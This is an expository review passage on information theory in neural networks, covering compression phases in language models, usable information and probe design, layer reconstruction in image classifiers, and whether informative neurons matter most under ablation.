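3. Divide the cosines by a small constant, the temperature. Then raise e to the power of each result and rescale the 100 values so that they add up to 1. These are the representation's shares in the 100 directions. At a low temperature the nearest direction gets almost everything.
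4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, which gives one probability distribution for the layer.
5. Take the entropy of this distribution and divide it by its maximum, log 100. The average over layers is the soft entropy of the model.

To estimate mutual information with the current token, the researchers repeat the last two steps for each token separately, for example using only the representations of "dog". They then average the results, weighting each token by how common it is, and subtract this average from the overall entropy.

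The estimate is the mutual information between the token and a single one of the 100 directions, drawn at random according to the shares, rather than between the token and its full representation. It cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, which is 1 on the normalised scale. The highest value Conklin and colleagues measured for any finished model was 0.15, or an average of about 1 bit per layer.

### Short sequences in place of the context

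The true input at each point is the whole preceding text. Estimating the entropy of representations given the input requires many representations of the same input, but most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each representation with a short sequence of one to four tokens and make a separate estimate for each length.

If each word in the sentence "the old dog chased the cat" is a token, the representation of "dog" has the one-token input label "dog" and output label "chased". Its two-token labels are "old dog" and "chased the". The output label can extend past the next token because errors on later predictions also shape this representation during training.

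### Two phases in some models

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, information about the input and the output first rose together. Then, for single tokens, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady. This second phase began roughly when the model's prediction error on C4 started to level off. The two phases resemble the fitting and compression phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described in 2017. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. For sequences of three or four tokens, information about both the input and the output fell in the second phase.

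The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not compress much afterwards. Its estimates oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line that Conklin and colleagues treat as optimal. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, trained on 11 trillion tokens, also did not approach the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must be a certain size to compress a given amount of data.

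The pattern was reversed in the Pythia family, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of the amount for the smallest OLMo2 model, so Conklin and colleagues argue that the small Pythia model had little enough data to be able to compress and the large one had not trained for long enough. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the two explanations together can fit almost any outcome, because any model that does not compress can be called either too small or undertrained. Training models of one size on different amounts of the same data would be a better test.

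Conklin's thesis reports another exception, BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Five BERT runs showed no overall compression over 2 million training steps, while five runs of a Pythia model of similar size did. A late compression phase therefore seems common in models that predict the next token, but it is not a general feature of training on language.

### Directions, temperature and lost information

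Soft entropy ignores vector length, so it does not fall when all activations merely shrink, whereas a binned estimate can. But adding the same vector to every activation can still lower it, even though the shift is easy to undo and so loses no information. For example, the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are about 5 degrees apart. The two points now have almost the same shares, so the estimate drops.

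The representations of language models often crowd into a narrow cone, and Conklin notes that soft entropy is related to this crowding. Some of the apparent compression could therefore come from the growth of a component that all representations share. Subtracting the average representation before the first step would show how much of it does.

The temperature also matters. Suppose there are four reference directions (north, east, south and west) and two equally common tokens, one whose representation always points north and one whose representation always points south. The direction identifies the token, so the true information is 1 bit. The estimates are:

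| Temperature | Estimated information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.69 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.96 bits |

Conklin and colleagues set the temperature once for each model, using a formula that depends on the number of activations per layer. With 5,120 activations, the temperature is about 0.005. They need the formula because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so larger models would look more uniform if every model had the same temperature. Since the temperature is constant during training, it cannot by itself produce the two phases, but it determines how large a change in angle must be to affect the estimate.

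Comparisons between models of different sizes are more sensitive to such choices. In Conklin's thesis, which used one fixed temperature, larger Pythia models had higher entropy when whole layers were measured, but the largest models looked more compressed when Conklin split the layers into pieces of 32 activations.

The paper's robustness checks support the two phases in the 7-billion-parameter model. Both phases still appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, with two other sets of text, and when rare and common tokens had equal weight. The checks did not include other temperatures. The evidence that the estimator recovers true entropy is also narrower than the paper implies. It comes from the thesis, which tested the method on bell-curve distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions. Conklin calls that procedure imperfect, partly because it must first convert soft entropy into another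 kind of entropy.

A model's soft entropy could show a perfectly stable fall without the model losing information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same representation at the last token. The proof covers transformers with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps. It first shows that the weights for which two prompts coincide form a set with zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random initial weights avoid it with probability 1. It then shows that training steps cannot move a range of weights with nonzero volume into that set. In the paper's billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same representation.

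At full precision, the last representation still identifies the entire prompt, just as each of the 4,096 patterns kept its own activations in the 2017 network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that transformers' residual connections also tend to inhibit compression, because they add a layer's result to its input instead of replacing it. The compression Conklin and colleagues measured is better described as a change in how representations spread over directions. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), which uses the same estimator on a different kind of model, describes it in roughly those terms.

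Crowding is an unreliable proxy for lost information, because the two can move in opposite directions. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 classifiers with built-in noise, which makes the true mutual information finite, and compared this information with how tightly each class's representations clustered. In both sets of experiments, tighter clusters tended to come with more information about the input (the rank correlations between information and looseness were −0.75 and −0.46 on the training data), but this pattern reversed in some training setups. The relation varies because information depends on the size of the noise as well as on the distance between points. Strong noise destroys information without forming clusters, while a tight cluster with very little noise can preserve fine distinctions.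 The argument about noise also applies to models that predict text, although the experiments used only classifiers.

### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues measure how well a model compresses by dividing the information its representations carry about the output by the information they carry about the input. They call this ratio optimality. A value of 1 means that all the information the representations carry about the preceding text is also information about the text that follows.

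This standard is too strict for most tasks. If the input is the fair bit from the first section and the output is its 90% accurate copy, a representation that stores the bit carries 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the output, a ratio of 0.53. Noisier representations have slightly higher ratios, but none can exceed 0.64. The true bottleneck curve therefore lies well below the line on which input and output information are equal. The same must hold for text, because the next token is rarely certain.

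Conklin and colleagues say in a footnote that their line is generally looser than the true curve. In an appendix they argue that the curve is close to straight until it levels off, and they computed it for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. The computed curve ended at the point they expected, where the representation holds everything the input reveals about the output. But the noisy bit also has such an end point, at 1 bit of input and 0.53 bits of output, and that point is far from the line. The end point alone therefore does not show that the curve follows the line before that point.

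Short sequences are also a problem because the line is a limit only if the input label contains everything the representation depends on. A one-token label does not, since the representation of "dog" in "the old dog" also depends on "the old". A representation could therefore land above the line by encoding a good guess about the next word and very little about the current one. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

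Sparse data can also make models appear closer to the line. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurs exactly once, fixing the four tokens up to and including the current one leaves a single representation, and so does fixing the four tokens that follow. The remaining entropy is then the same in both cases, and the ratio is exactly 1 even for a model with random weights. Conklin and colleagues found that models lie closer to the line with longer sequences, and suggest this is because the training objective pushes models to represent each token in its context. Rare sequences would produce the same pattern. The paper's estimates for up to three tokens began to settle after 5,000 samples, which is somewhat reassuring, but many three-token sequences are still rare in a sample of a few million tokens. The paper reports no control with shuffled labels, which would show how high the ratio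 gets by chance.

Each checkpoint processed the same text, so rare sequences cannot easily explain why the 7-billion-parameter model moved towards the line and the 1-billion-parameter model moved away. This difference is real, but the claim that many finished models are near-optimal compressors is much weaker, because it depends on where the true curve lies.

### A different estimate: FlowNIB

In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) also plot language models on the information plane, but during fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining in which the model learns a specific task. Their method, FlowNIB, estimates information with an additional neural network, trained to score how much more often an input and a representation occur together than they would by chance. FlowNIB divides this estimate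 by the square of the representation's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. Doubling the effective dimension without changing the information therefore cuts the plotted value to a quarter.

The plots show an early fitting phase and a later compression phase, but this is poor evidence that the phases arise naturally. FlowNIB's objective is

α Î(X;Z) + (1 − α) Î(Z;Y)

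where X is the input, Z the representation, Y the label, and Î the normalised estimate. Training tries to make this sum large. The weight α starts near 1, which rewards information about the input, and declines towards 0, which rewards information about the label. When Kowsher and colleagues lowered α more slowly, compression came later. They also list two distinguishable phases among the conditions for a valid information plane. In the OLMo2 study, by contrast, the measurement had no influence on training, so its second phase is a stronger result.

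The main claim for FlowNIB is that models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, carry more information than models that read only from left to right. The supporting theorem is correct, but it compares a left-to-right representation with the same representation plus a right-to-left part, and adding a part can never reduce information. It shows little about real models, because BERT is not a left-to-right model with an extra part. The estimates on real models were higher for the bidirectional ones, but those models also differ from the left-to-right ones in training data and design.

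### Benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates with average scores on six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. The sample was 47 models from six families. The inputs and outputs here are single tokens, and the correlations are between ranks:

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
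| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The ratio is a moderately good predictor, and they calculated it from general web text, without using any benchmark questions. It did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07). They suggest using the ratio to choose between saved copies of a model or to decide when to stop pretraining, but leave testing both uses to future work.

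The negative correlation in the first row may reflect greater use of context more than forgetting. If a model takes more account of context, the vector for the same word points in different directions in different sentences, and its direction carries less information about the word. Conklin and colleagues found that better models devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to the tokens before it. Low "complexity" for single tokens can therefore mean a richer representation of the text.

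The preference estimate uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human or other raters preferred, and measures how much a representation's direction reveals about whether it comes from the preferred answer. The correlation of 0.76 is high, but what the estimate captures is unclear. The preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct, as the researchers note. A model that can tell good answers from bad ones should also score well on benchmarks, so the estimate and the benchmark scores may measure the same ability. Preferred answers may also differ in length or style. Further training after pretraining is another possible common cause, since it raised preference information in the Llama family and is meant to make models better at following instructions.

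Models from the same developer share data and methods, so the 47 models are fewer than 47 independent cases. The researchers also adjusted the correlations for the number of parameters, but not for differences in training data or release date. Conklin's thesis makes a cleaner comparison of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seed. Overall entropy had almost no correlation with later accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question (0.04), and only a weak correlation with accuracy at judging sentiment (−0.15). The share of information about neighbouring words did correlate with accuracy on the first task (0.41), and the share about single words with accuracy on the second (0.25). The p-values are probably too small, because each of the 25 models is counted five times, once for each fine-tuned version. Still, when size and data were constant, the kind of information was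 more closely related to accuracy than the amount of compression was.

In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the paper, Conklin offers a causal explanation. He argues that discarding detail brings things with similar roles close together, so a model can handle a new prompt because it lands near familiar ones. The essay illustrates compression with the trillions of words of training text that are reduced to gigabytes of weights. The plots instead show how much information a representation contains about the text the model is currently reading, so a model could memorise much of its training text and still have a low value on the horizontal axis.

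The causal explanation also needs an experiment that changes a model's compression while keeping its size and data fixed, and then measures its scores. A correlation across models cannot replace this experiment. It also cannot explain why a model gets a particular question right or wrong, because the ratio is a single number for the whole model, averaged over layers and millions of tokens, and does not vary between questions.

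## How much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output

A reversibly scrambled photograph keeps all its mutual information with the label, however hard it is to unscramble. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of information that depends on what the decoder can compute.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues count only the information that a decoder from a stated, limited family V can extract. Each decoder f takes a value x and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, and the lowest loss in the family is

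H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to x. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. Like mutual information, it is never negative and is zero when X and Y are independent, but the usable information X carries about Y can differ from what Y carries about X. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring the product is hard, so for fast decoders the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about the primes.

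Suppose half of all points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the other half around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The task is to tell which circle a point is on from its two coordinates. The coordinates determine the circle, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it.

A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, then converts it into a probability using an S-shaped curve. Every point has an opposite point on the same circle, and any weights that raise the sum at one lower it equally at the other. Because of the curve's shape, the increase in loss at one of these points is larger than the reduction at the other, so the best weights are zero. The decoder then predicts a probability of 50% everywhere. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the coordinates, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

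Adding the squared radius as a third input lets a linear decoder separate the two circles. The squared radius is 1 on the inner circle and 4 on the outer one, so the decoder can put its threshold at 2.5. With a weight of 4 on the squared radius, the sums are −6 and +6 and the loss is about 0.004 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the squared radius is determined by the coordinates.

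(The result depends on scoring probabilities. A line that touches the inner circle has a third of the outer circle beyond it, so a rule that calls only those points "outer" is right two-thirds of the time. Plain accuracy would give the coordinates some credit.)

Processing can therefore create usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a computed feature adds no new information but can make existing information more usable. Here, squaring the coordinates helped because the linear decoder could not do it itself. A classifier's final step is usually a linear decoder, so its earlier layers must similarly put information about the label into a form that the decoder can use.

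Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear decoders with bounded inputs and weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples and does not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The drawback is that the amount of usable information in a representation depends on the family of decoders.

### How strong should a probe be?

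Researchers have argued for years about which family of probes to use on language models. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from a model's representations, either the model had already learned the grammar or the probe learned it during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, whatever its context, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The assignment is arbitrary, so a probe can succeed only by memorising it. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, the percentages were:

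| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

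Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the best probe for measuring how much information a representation contains is the most accurate one, however complex. The label's entropy minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the representation. The gap is the probe's own error, so a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. In their English data, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least 3.38 bits about part of speech. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

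Pimentel and colleagues proved that researchers would learn nothing about the model from a perfect probe. If no two words in context share a representation, which is almost certain, BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Real probes are far from perfect. In an experiment, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a fixed vector for each word, which ignores context and so cannot contain more information than BERT's representations. The fixed vectors still got the higher estimate in six of eleven languages, because the probes had limited data to learn from. Even these strong probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

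The bound is correct, but it is a reason to use strong probes only if the goal is to measure the total information in a representation. For language models that total is known in advance, so only a limited decoder can show a difference between two representations. The choice of limit is still somewhat arbitrary, so a result that holds for decoders of several strengths is stronger evidence than one that holds for a single strength.

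The control also has to account for any shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transferring an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transfers of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

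The same problem affects tests that intervene on the model. Some researchers use these to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. They learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the part that corresponds to one variable between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time on a grammatical task they could not perform.

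### Reconstructing patches in nine image classifiers

Spiridonov and colleagues use limited decoders to measure how much of its input each layer preserves. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position of an image. Each filter reads a small patch and produces one number. A layer that receives 128 numbers at each position and has 128 filters covering 3 × 3 positions turns each patch of 1,152 numbers into 128.

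For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the layer's output at that position. They then scored it on patches from 8,000 other images:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average patch scores 0. Xu and colleagues showed that, apart from a scale factor, this score is the usable information that linear decoders can extract when they predict Gaussian distributions with fixed variance. The best linear decoder can be computed exactly, so the score does not depend on how well the decoder was trained.

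They compared three versions of every layer, each with its own decoder: one with the network's trained weights, one with random weights, and one with weights trained together with the decoder to reconstruct the patch. The last version indicates how much of the patch a layer of that width could preserve if it were trained only to do so.

In seven of the nine networks, the R² of trained layers with filters larger than 1 × 1 fell from about 1 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in the final such layer. The layers trained for reconstruction did better than the other two versions almost everywhere, so the classifiers' layers preserve less of their input than they could.

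Each score measures the share of a layer's input from the previous layer that can be reconstructed, not the share of the original photograph. The scores understate what the whole layer preserves, because neighbouring patches overlap and the decoder uses the output at only one position. If the layer with 128 filters is applied at every position, its output has as many numbers as its input, even though the output for each patch has one-ninth as many numbers as the patch.

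Depth was not the best predictor. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance of a layer's patches and divided this by the number of filters. They call the result effective compression. Four ResNet50 layers of the same shape show why it helps:

| Layer | Nominal compression | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
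| Second | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's patches vary in fewer directions, so 128 numbers describe them better. Rank correlations between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Depth correlated with R² at least as strongly in networks that repeat one type of layer (−0.97 in VGG16), but it had no significant correlation in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate. Layers with an effective compression below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth.

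Part of this relation follows from counting dimensions. A linear decoder that receives 128 numbers can vary its reconstruction in at most 128 directions, so if the patches need several times as many, the reconstruction must lose some of their variance. Effective compression therefore explains the pattern mainly through the layer's width and input statistics, regardless of what its weights have learned.

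### Architecture and learning

Most of a layer's recoverability needs no learning in that layer. To measure how much the trained weights matter, Spiridonov and colleagues subtracted the random layer's R² from the trained layer's in 13 models. These included VGG16 and ResNet18 models trained on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The average difference was negative in 10 of the models, so the trained weights preserved slightly less of the input than random ones. The averages ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

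The comparison measures only the effect of training that layer's own weights, because the random version still receives its input from the trained layers before it. Those earlier layers can have a large effect. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, the gap between the two datasets was the same for trained and random weights (0.12), so the difference came from the inputs.

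Two older studies randomised the whole network. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) adjusted white noise until its activations matched those of a photograph, and got better reconstructions with an untrained VGG network than with a trained one. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trained a second network to reconstruct the images. The error grew quickly with depth for the trained VGG but slowly for the random one, while trained and random AlexNet differed little. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. Training made the picture harder to recover from VGG, probably because it removes or rearranges detail that does not help predict the label.

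A trained layer differs from a random one in many ways, so Spiridonov and colleagues also copied one property at a time onto random weights. The properties were the singular vectors of the weights (the directions the layer responds to), the singular values (the strength of each response), how often each filter is active, and the scale and shift of batch normalisation, which standardises activations.

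| Property copied from the trained layer | Average effect on R² | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Higher | 11 of 13 |
| Strengths | Lower | 13 of 13 |
| How often each filter is active | Lower | 13 of 13 |
| Scale and shift of batch normalisation | Lower | 9 of 10 |

The first result probably arises because trained filters line up with directions in which real patches vary a lot. A filter that outputs zero for most patches cannot distinguish among those patches. In ResNet50, the directions raised the measure by 0.035, the strengths and the activity each lowered it by about 0.02, and the trained layers ended up within 0.003 of random ones. A trained network can therefore look untrained on this measure because the effects of training nearly cancel.

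No single property accounted for the difference between trained and random layers in every network. By a rule fixed in advance, a single property accounted for it in five of the nine ImageNet networks: filter activity in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, batch normalisation in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and directions in MobileNetV2. Eight properties were tested in each network, so some of these matches could be due to chance. Many of the effects are also tiny, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat anything below about 0.01 as too small to trust.

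That threshold comes from a check with stronger decoders, which add a small neural network to the linear one. In true bottleneck layers, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the linear scores are lower bounds. The decoders failed both preset quality requirements, one on whether the scores had levelled off and the other on how well a decoder could fit shuffled patches. The comparison between trained and random weights was more robust, keeping the same sign in 18 of 20 cases.

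A layer with a higher R² can carry less information about its input. Suppose a patch consists of three independent numbers with variances of 10, 1 and 1, and the layer's output has noise with a variance of 0.01. A layer that passes on only the first number gets an R² of 0.83 and carries 5.0 bits. One that passes on only the other two gets 0.17 but carries 6.7 bits. This happens because R² gives more weight to directions with more variance, while mutual information includes every difference in the input that can still be detected through the noise.

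R² and information also disagreed for real filters. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches of four ResNet18 layers as bell-curve distributions, which let them calculate the information exactly. In two of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones but had a higher R² when noise was low. They also compared encoders trained on a labelling task with random ones, using tiny black-and-white patches. The linear decoder's score identified the encoder with more information in only 68% of pairs, against 90% for the best possible decoder. The small differences in R² between trained and random layers are therefore a weak guide to which carries more information.

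### What remains in the last layers

In language models, the strongest decoders recover nearly all of the input text. A token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens, so a decoder with access to the model can rebuild a prompt from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed representation exactly, then moves on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues used gradients to choose promising candidates and recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of the same model. Their search is slower, but its errors are easy to detect.

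Such a search runs the model many times, which is far more computation than a linear decoder can do. *What do your logits know?* tests what simple probes can read from three models that take both images and text. Each model was given a picture and a question such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", and told to reply in one word. Many of the pictures were artificial scenes with three to ten objects, so the researchers knew every detail that the question left out. They trained linear probes on the model's internal representations and on its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token.

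For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results on two of these details were:

| What the probe receives | Accuracy on the target's size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Representation in the best layer | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top logits, one per model layer (30–40) | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Top logits, five per model layer | 0.84 | 0.99 |

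The scores for "yes" and "no" contain little beyond the answer. From a few hundred logits, however, the probe could recover nearly as much about the target's size as from the best internal representation, and a good deal about objects the question never mentioned. It could also recover details of the target that were not in the question, though less accurately than those that were. With only 20 logits per answer, which many commercial services provide, the probe still did better than the baseline on both details.

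The last layer therefore retains much more information about the input than you would expect from a one-word answer. Training may not be the reason, since untrained image networks also preserve a great deal of information about their input. In practice, the extra details did not change how likely the models were to answer "yes", so being able to decode them with a probe is not evidence that the models used them.

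## Do the neurons that carry the most information matter most?

A neuron's activation may reveal whether a photograph shows a dog, but whether the network relies on that neuron to recognise dogs is a separate question. The information a neuron carries about a label is fairly easy to measure, because it avoids the worst estimation problems of information about the input. Geiger notes that it is finite for any finite set of classes, and that binning can estimate it well with enough data. One neuron with two bins and ten classes gives only 20 combinations to count. Researchers have tested whether networks rely on informative neurons mainly by removing neurons.

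### Information present and information used

Suppose half of all photographs show dogs, and a neuron outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. It carries 1 bit about the label, which is the maximum. But if all its outgoing weights are zero, no later neuron receives that bit, and removing the neuron changes nothing. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give this counterexample in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*

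Suppose two neurons both output 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron outputs "dog" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Either one suffices, as in the first section's example, so only removing both changes the answers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, use such a pair to show that two neurons can both score highly although one could replace the other. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either neuron would prevent the later neuron from ever outputting "dog". The two neurons' activations, and so every information measure computed from them, are the same in both cases, because only the later neuron's threshold differs.

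A neuron with no information about the label can also matter. In the first section's example, where the network must compare two bits, neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a neuron acts as a gate. The message is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the gate neuron independently outputs 0 or −2 with equal probability. A ReLU neuron adds the two, so its output equals the message when the gate is at 0 and is zero when the gate is at −2. While the gate varies, the output carries 0.31 bits about the message. Fixing the gate at 0 raises this to 1 bit, although the gate's activation carries no information about the message, alone or in combination with other neurons.

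### Removing one unit at a time

These examples show that the neurons carrying the most information need not be the most important, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the convolutional networks, a unit was the output of one filter at all positions.

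Their main measure was class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0.

Selectivity and mutual information can rank neurons in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that outputs 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of 1 but carries only 0.47 bits about the class. A neuron that outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of 0.38 but carries 1 bit. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of neurons and raised their mutual information.

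Neither measure predicted the damage well. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, and in the ImageNet network selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which was also a poor predictor in general, although it had some relationship to the damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

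One reason may be that they averaged the damage over all classes. If a network needs a unit for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing that unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the damage to each class separately and found that some units mattered a great deal to particular classes. Amjad and colleagues report that, in one of its tests, removing the ten units in a layer most informative about a class lowered the detection of that class by more than 40% on average. As a control, Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions, which combine many units. The units were more specialised for particular classes than the random directions were, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy. A unit's information about a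 class seems to predict the effect of removing it better when the damage is measured on that same class.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude from this experiment that networks do not need class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse.

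### Removing neurons in order of information

Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by a measure, removed them cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest, and tracked the classification error. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. Dividing each neuron's output into two bins gave similar results to using finer bins.

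They compared three measures: the entropy of the neuron's binned activation, its mutual information with the class, and a form of selectivity based on information theory:

max over classes y of Σ p(t|y) log₂ [ p(t|y) / p(t) ]

The sum runs over the neuron's bins t and measures how far the neuron's behaviour for one class differs from its behaviour overall. The neuron active for one of the ten classes scores 3.32 bits, and the neuron active for five scores 1 bit.

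Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together by mutual information and found that removing the lowest-ranked neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was mild in one training setup and severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Taken at face value, this means that uninformative neurons matter more than informative ones.

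The explanation is that the layers differ. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that say little about the class individually, but the second layer depends on them. Neurons in the second layer carry more information each, but many of them duplicate one another. Four hypothetical neurons show the effect:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
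| A | First | 0.1 bits | 5 |
| B | First | 0.2 bits | 6 |
| C | Second | 0.6 bits | 1 |
| D | Second | 0.7 bits | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between information and importance is −0.6. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer of their ReLU networks and found that removing informative neurons generally did more damage than removing uninformative ones.

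This does not fully account for the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also looked at each layer separately. In their CIFAR-10 network, selectivity was negatively related to damage in the early layers and unrelated to it in the later ones. But their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues also found only a weak relation in networks trained with it. The relation was weak too for sigmoid networks, whose S-shaped activation function saturates at 0 and 1. A positive relation within layers is therefore common in some kinds of network but not a general rule.

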